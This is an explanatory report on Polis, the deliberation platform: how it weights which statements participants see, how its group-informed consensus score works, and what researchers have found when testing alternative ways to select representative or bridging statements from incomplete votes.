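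Novelty gives new statements a chance to collect votes. It equals 1 + 8 × 2<sup>−votes/5</sup>, which is 9 for a statement without votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen. This bonus fades at the same rate however many statements the conversation has, though Small and colleagues say the rate should probably depend on that number. They call the whole formula "somewhat ad hoc and heuristic".

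Finally, Polis squares the product, so a statement with twice another's product is four times as likely to appear. The table shows the results for five statements with an extremity of 0.

| Votes so far | Agreement rate | 1 − pass rate | Novelty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 0.92 | 0.92 | 3 | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 0.50 | 0.92 | 3 | 1.89 |
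| 10 disagree | 0.08 | 0.92 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3 | 0.0004 |

After ten votes, a statement that everyone agrees with is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone disagrees with. Gelauff, who derived this figure from the source code, calculates that the ratio reaches 961 after thirty votes if extremity is equal. Early passes lower a statement's chances even more. If the first three people pass on a new statement, its priority falls from 5.06 to 0.06, and it may be a long time before a fourth person sees it. The priority never reaches zero, so any accepted statement can still appear at any time, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* notes, but the chance may be tiny in a busy conversation.

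Showing fewer unpopular statements saves participants' time, but it also makes it harder to find proposals that every group rejects, which are a kind of common ground too. Group-informed consensus also favors shared agreement over shared opposition because it multiplies only agreement rates. Shared opposition shows up as consensus only if someone writes the opposite statement and people agree with it.

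### Does routing inflate agreement?

Gelauff found that Polis gave every statement an equal chance of appearing until January 2018. The Uber conversation therefore ran without weighted routing, and Small and colleagues say they advised moderators at the time to limit the number of statements more strictly. A bug restored equal chances from March 2025 to July 2026.

Gelauff's collection has 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author, and 81.7% of them drew more agreement than disagreement. Routing could contribute to this in several ways, some of which affect the results more than others.

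Showing popular statements more often raises the share of agree votes in a conversation. Suppose 90% of people agree with one statement and 10% with another. If both appear equally often, half of all votes are agrees. If the popular one appears ten times as often, the share rises to 83%, and participants may think people agree more than they do. But the agreement rates for the two statements are still 90% and 10%, so their consensus scores need not change much.

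Routing can also distort the rate for a single statement, though probably in the other direction. Later votes tend to bring a statement's rate back to its true level, but Polis collects fewer of them when early voters happen to disagree with the statement than when they happen to agree. On average, this makes statements look slightly less popular than they are.

Unpopular statements may also never collect enough votes to enter the analysis, but this effect seems small in Gelauff's data. Statements with more agreement than disagreement make up 80.2% of those with at least one vote and 83.6% of those with at least fifty. If routing had kept many unpopular statements from collecting enough votes, the first figure should be much lower.

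The effect may be larger when comparing opening seeds with participants' own statements, which draw less disagreement. Among statements with at least seven votes from people other than their author, 84.2% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of seeds. Unpopular seeds can collect seven votes in the first hours, when Polis has few other statements to show. An unpopular statement submitted later may never reach seven because Polis has many others to show. Participants may also learn from the popular statements they see and write similar ones, as Gelauff suggests.

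The bug offers a way to distinguish between these explanations. If routing accounts for much of the gap between seeds and participants' statements, the gap should be smaller in conversations where every statement had an equal chance of being shown. If people prefer to write things that others will accept, the gap should stay about the same. Conversations from before 2018 could provide a second comparison.

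Gelauff proposes the test but has not carried it out. The main difficulty is working out which conversations the bug affected, because some conveners run their own copies of the software and may not have installed the faulty version. The vote records could help, since participants cannot choose their next statement. If widely rejected statements kept receiving votes as quickly as popular ones, the conversation probably gave every statement an equal chance of being shown. Topics and participants would still differ between the periods, so it would be best to compare similar conversations run by the same convener before and after March 2025.

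## Tests of the consensus score and proposed alternatives

Policymakers usually see only a short list of statements from a conversation, so it matters how the software picks them. Since 2023, researchers outside the Polis team have tested group-informed consensus, which multiplies together a statement's agreement rates in all opinion groups, and have proposed other ways to choose statements.

### Lists that leave people out

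The simplest list contains the statements with the most support overall, which Polis also shows. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, the first set can fill the whole list. They treat the choice as an election in which statements are the candidates, and borrow a test of fairness called justified representation. When *n* people choose *k* statements, a group of at least *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve a place on the list. If all the members of such a group agree with the same statement, at least one of them must agree with a statement on the list.

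Suppose 12 people vote on six statements about pets and the convener wants a list of three. Seven people agree only with the three statements that praise dogs, and five agree only with the three that praise cats. If the convener picks the statements with the most support, all three will be about dogs. Justified representation requires at least one cat statement, because the five cat lovers agree on a statement and the group only needs 12/3 = 4 people to qualify.

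Group-informed consensus doesn't help here. If Polis divides these people into dog lovers and cat lovers, each dog statement scores 8/9 × 1/7 = 0.13 and each cat statement scores 1/9 × 6/7 = 0.10. The convener should be able to tell from the low scores that there is no consensus, but the top three statements are still all about dogs. Polis would separately show the statements that distinguish the cat lovers. Halpern and colleagues accept that this has produced interesting results, but note that it doesn't guarantee a representative summary.

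Proportional approval voting is one rule that does. For each person, it gives a list one point for the first statement they agree with, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Three dog statements earn 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 12.8 points. Two dog statements and one cat statement earn 7 × 1.5 + 5 = 15.5, the highest possible total.

### Choosing from incomplete votes

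That calculation needs every participant's vote on every statement. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement A, and the other half agree only with B and C. All three statements have 50% support, and a fair list of two must include A. But if each participant has voted on at most one of the three, nobody can tell from the votes that B and C have the same supporters. Choosing two at random would leave out A one time in three, and half the participants would then agree with nothing on the list.

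Halpern and colleagues prove that this problem can become severe if the software selects each person's statements in advance. For some list lengths, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements, so doubling the statements would require about 2,000 times as many people. A method that uses earlier votes to choose what to show next needs far fewer participants. The number grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, although it rises steeply with the length of the list. Polis's routing also adapts to earlier votes, but it doesn't search for people whom the current list leaves out.

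The researchers tested their methods on 13 Polis datasets, with lists of five, seven and ten statements. They predicted the missing votes to simulate complete conversations, and let each simulated participant vote on 20 statements. The list of best-supported statements, chosen with access to every vote, missed their benchmark in 38% of cases. Their best adaptive method missed it in 17%, with far less information. Meeting the benchmark guarantees a stronger form of justified representation, but a list that misses it may still be fair. The test compared their methods with overall support, so it provides little evidence about group-informed consensus.

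### A trial of three summaries

People may not feel represented by a list that passes a mathematical test. Venkat (2024) therefore ran a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample, reported in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*. Participants judged how well summaries from three methods represented their concerns. Polis's summary was based on opinion groups, the second came from a social-choice method designed to cover all perspectives, and the third came from an argumentation method designed to avoid contradictions within each perspective.

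The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of method matters to participants, but the thesis's abstract gives neither the sample size nor the size of the difference, so it doesn't show how much a convener would gain by switching. Venkat also says the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real conversations. The trial asked about representation, which the method is designed for, but a summary could represent everyone's concerns well without containing anything they all agree on.

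A practical drawback of the argumentation method in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) is that it requires information about which statements conflict. A moderator, the participants or language software must supply that information, whereas Polis needs only the votes.

### Who loses when bridging wins

Researchers call a statement "bridging" if people who usually disagree support it. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that rewarding such statements could plausibly favour moderate views and leave out people with more ideological ones. In their example, fans of two rival basketball teams like posts about a man who once played for both teams. A bridging score would fill the page with posts about him, although most fans came to read about their own team.

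Researchers examined ten questions about campus protests from Remesh, a commercial platform where people write answers and vote on one another's. The questions came from two sessions with about 300 participants each. For each question, the researchers chose the eight comments with the highest bridging scores. A comment's bridging score was its lowest agreement rate among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. On average, 15% of people agreed with none of the eight comments. When the researchers also required justified representation, this fell to 4%, and the total bridging score fell by only about 6%.

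The requirement lowered the score of the eight-comment list only slightly, because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy it and at least six places remained for the highest-scoring comments. In the worst case the researchers could construct, the requirement would cut the list's score to an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

These results show that a bridging list can leave people out, but not that it favours moderates. Requiring justified representation helped all three political groups, including the centrists, on every question. Some of the votes were Remesh's estimates of how people would have voted on comments they didn't see. The score was also the lowest rate among groups defined by politics, whereas Polis multiplies the rates of groups it finds in the votes.

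### Thirty from each group

The difference between the lowest rate and the product matters. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and two statements that each have 60 supporters.

| | Group of 70 | Group of 30 | Product of rates | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 42 agree (60%) | 18 agree (60%) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
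| Equal numbers | 30 agree (43%) | 30 agree (100%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The Polis product ranks the second statement higher, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. This is because, with fixed group sizes, the product depends on the number of pairs of supporters with one person from each group, which is 42 × 18 = 756 for the first statement and 30 × 30 = 900 for the second. Polis also makes a small adjustment to each rate, which is left out here and doesn't change the order.

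Blair and colleagues don't treat either preference as a mistake. Equal rates suit someone who wants a statement to be equally acceptable in every group, while equal numbers suit someone who wants it to connect as many people as possible across a divide. But a convener who tells the public that a statement has "consensus" probably has the first goal in mind, and the Polis score follows the second.

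Their main objection is that Polis uses a single set of groups. People who disagree about taxes may agree about immigration, so a single grouping can easily miss the divide on one of these issues.

### Using every statement as a dividing line

Blair and colleagues instead use each statement to divide the participants into those who support it and those who don't. To score a statement, they measure how well it bridges each of these splits and average the results. They prove that any score must take this form if it meets three conditions: it treats all participants alike, doesn't change if every participant is duplicated, and combines the results from two sets of statements in proportion to their size.

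They propose two ways to score each split. The first, pairwise disagreement, is:

4 × (share of participants who support both statements) × (share who support only the one being scored)

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben preferred dogs, Chloe and Dev preferred cats, and all four agreed that pets need regular check-ups. The check-ups statement's score is an average over all three statements. Half of the participants support both the check-ups and dogs statements and half support only the check-ups statement, so the dogs statement gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The cats statement also gives 1. The check-ups statement itself gives 0, because nobody can both support and oppose it, so the average is 2/3. The dogs statement scores 0 because its two supporters agree on all three statements.

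This average is proportional to the total disagreement between all pairs of a statement's supporters, where a pair's disagreement is the share of statements on which their votes differ. A statement therefore scores well if it has many supporters who vote differently from one another on other statements.

Like the Polis product, pairwise disagreement is higher when the groups have equal numbers of supporters than when they have equal rates of support. In the example with groups of 70 and 30 people, it is 0.36 for 30 supporters in each group and 0.30 for equal rates. Unlike the Polis product, it doesn't depend on how the opponents are divided between the groups. If the groups had 50 people each, with 30 supporters in both, pairwise disagreement would still be 0.36, but the Polis product would fall from 0.43 to 0.36.

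The second option, the *p*-mean, prefers equal rates. If a share *w* of participants is on one side of a split, and the agreement rates on the two sides are *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the result is:

(*w* × *a*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *w*) × *a*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The convener chooses *p*. When *p* is 1, the formula gives overall support regardless of the divide. Lower values give more weight to the less favourable side, and at minus infinity only the lower rate counts. Blair and colleagues used minus infinity in most of their tests.

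Both scores depend on which statements people submit. Ten rewordings of one complaint would count as ten divides, so a convener who leaves duplicates in would give that complaint extra weight. Blair and colleagues expect moderation to remove irrelevant statements and suggest giving less weight to platitudes.

### The centrist who came eleventh

Blair and colleagues compared the scores on complete votes, using surveys from the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections in which voters could approve of several candidates. In 2007, both new scores ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. He had 47% approval, from supporters with varied views. The Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12, and its top candidate had 43% approval, from supporters who were more alike.

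This is a striking failure if the aim is to find someone who appeals across divides, but it isn't typical. In 2002, the Polis score and the *p*-mean chose the same candidate. In three smaller datasets, where 60 to 82 voters chose posters or tutorials, the rankings were mostly similar. In two of them, all three scores chose the same winner.

The researchers then hid some of the French votes and checked how far each score's ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. The new scores stayed close to their original rankings when votes were missing at random. The Polis ranking became noticeably less stable once fewer than half the votes remained. When the researchers hid votes in the pattern that Polis's routing would produce, the Polis ranking's tau became negative when few votes remained. In the real Polis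 datasets they looked at, the median share of votes present was 15.5%.

That comparison makes Polis look worse than it should. Someone who votes on 15.5% of 200 statements has cast 31 votes, but 15.5% of 12 candidates is fewer than two. The researchers' version of the Polis calculation also dropped anyone with fewer than seven votes. If they applied this rule after hiding votes, as their description implies, keeping a random 15% of the votes would leave only about two of the 2,836 voters from 2007. Much of the instability could come from applying a rule designed for long lists of statements to a short list of candidates.

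The test also compared each score with its own ranking from the full data, so it measured stability and not correctness. A score that always listed the candidates alphabetically would get a perfect result. Stability matters, since a convener shouldn't get a different list just because some people left early, but the most stable score doesn't necessarily give the best list.

Blair and colleagues also prove that their scores can be estimated from incomplete votes if each person's chance of voting on a statement doesn't depend on their opinions. The guarantee is very conservative. With 100 statements, each seen by at least 15.5% of participants, their formula for pairwise disagreement would require about 1.8 billion participants to be 95% sure of an error below 0.1. They acknowledge that recruiting so many people is unrealistic and rely on the experiments to show that far fewer are enough.

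Their only ranking of actual Polis statements comes from a conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements. Each score chose a different winner:

- The Polis score chose a prediction that customers would have to pay more and might go out less (59% support).
- The *p*-mean chose a statement that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%).
- Pairwise disagreement chose one that called the policy a good but imperfect start on reducing inequality (72%).

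The statement selected using the *p*-mean had more support than the one selected using Polis's score, and its supporters were more varied. There is no outside standard for judging which of the three statements Seattle should have acted on.

### Agreement on the obvious

None of these scores separates useful agreements from truisms. "Pets need regular check-ups" got the highest pairwise disagreement score because nobody opposed it. Justified representation has the same weakness, since a single statement that everyone accepts represents everyone. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues removed from their tests any statement with more than 60% support.

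*Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by considering how much people care about a topic. In a debate on AI, for example, agreement on whether companies should publish their models would mean more than agreement that most past progress came from universities, which isn't what people are arguing about.

Their method places statements along a line, with similar positions close together, and selects the stretch with the most net support (agrees minus disagrees). Suppose ten people vote on five statements, and the net support from left to right is +8, −10, +4, +4 and +2. The first statement is the most popular, but the method selects the last three because they total +10, more than any other stretch. A topic therefore counts for more when people write additional statements about it that have net support.

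This would help if people wrote mostly about what divides them. But participants also write many truisms, as they did in the public principles collected for Anthropic's model, and a large group of popular truisms would win under this method too. The researchers have tested it only on simulated voters, each of whom accepted a single stretch of the line, but real opinions on a subject like Uber may not fit on one line.

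### Comparing the rules side by side

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways to choose a list of statements, using six questions from the same Remesh data on protests. For each list, it measures how many people agreed with none of the statements, whether any statement was acceptable to all political groups, and how much the statements repeated each other or missed other opinions. No method was best on every measure.

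The differences were clearest on two controversial questions, where five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of people unrepresented. Choosing the most popular opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Bridging consistently did better than popularity and found the most widely acceptable opinions. Rules based on justified representation left out the fewest people when the list was very short. The researchers' own rule, which also avoids near-duplicates, usually did best with two or three opinions. With longer lists, choosing varied opinions could work better than some of the representation rules.

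The researchers found similar results with complete votes from an online citizens' assembly in the UK. Like Revel and colleagues, they measured bridging by the lowest rate among political groups, so the good results for bridging may not apply to the Polis product. The findings still suggest that a convener should first decide what the list is for. A bridging score works for finding a policy that all sides could accept, but summarizing what the public thinks requires a rule that protects representation.

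### A score people can check

The Polis score is simple enough that anyone with each group's votes can work it out on a calculator and see which group lowered a statement's score. Pairwise disagreement is easy to describe but harder to check by hand, because in a conversation with 200 statements each score is an average over 200 splits.

The groups are harder to check, and the score depends on them, as the Computational Democracy Project warns. Blair and colleagues tested this by recalculating the scores for a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they used Polis's own groups, their results matched the official scores almost exactly. When they formed new groups from the same votes, following Polis's method as closely as they could, about 11% of the pairs of statements changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

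Nobody can reliably recover Polis's groups from the exported votes, so an outsider can check the multiplication but not the grouping, which is the step that matters most. The new scores take more computing but need only the votes, so two people using the same file should get the same answer. A convener can calculate them alongside the Polis score once voting ends and examine any statement that ranks high on one score and low on another.
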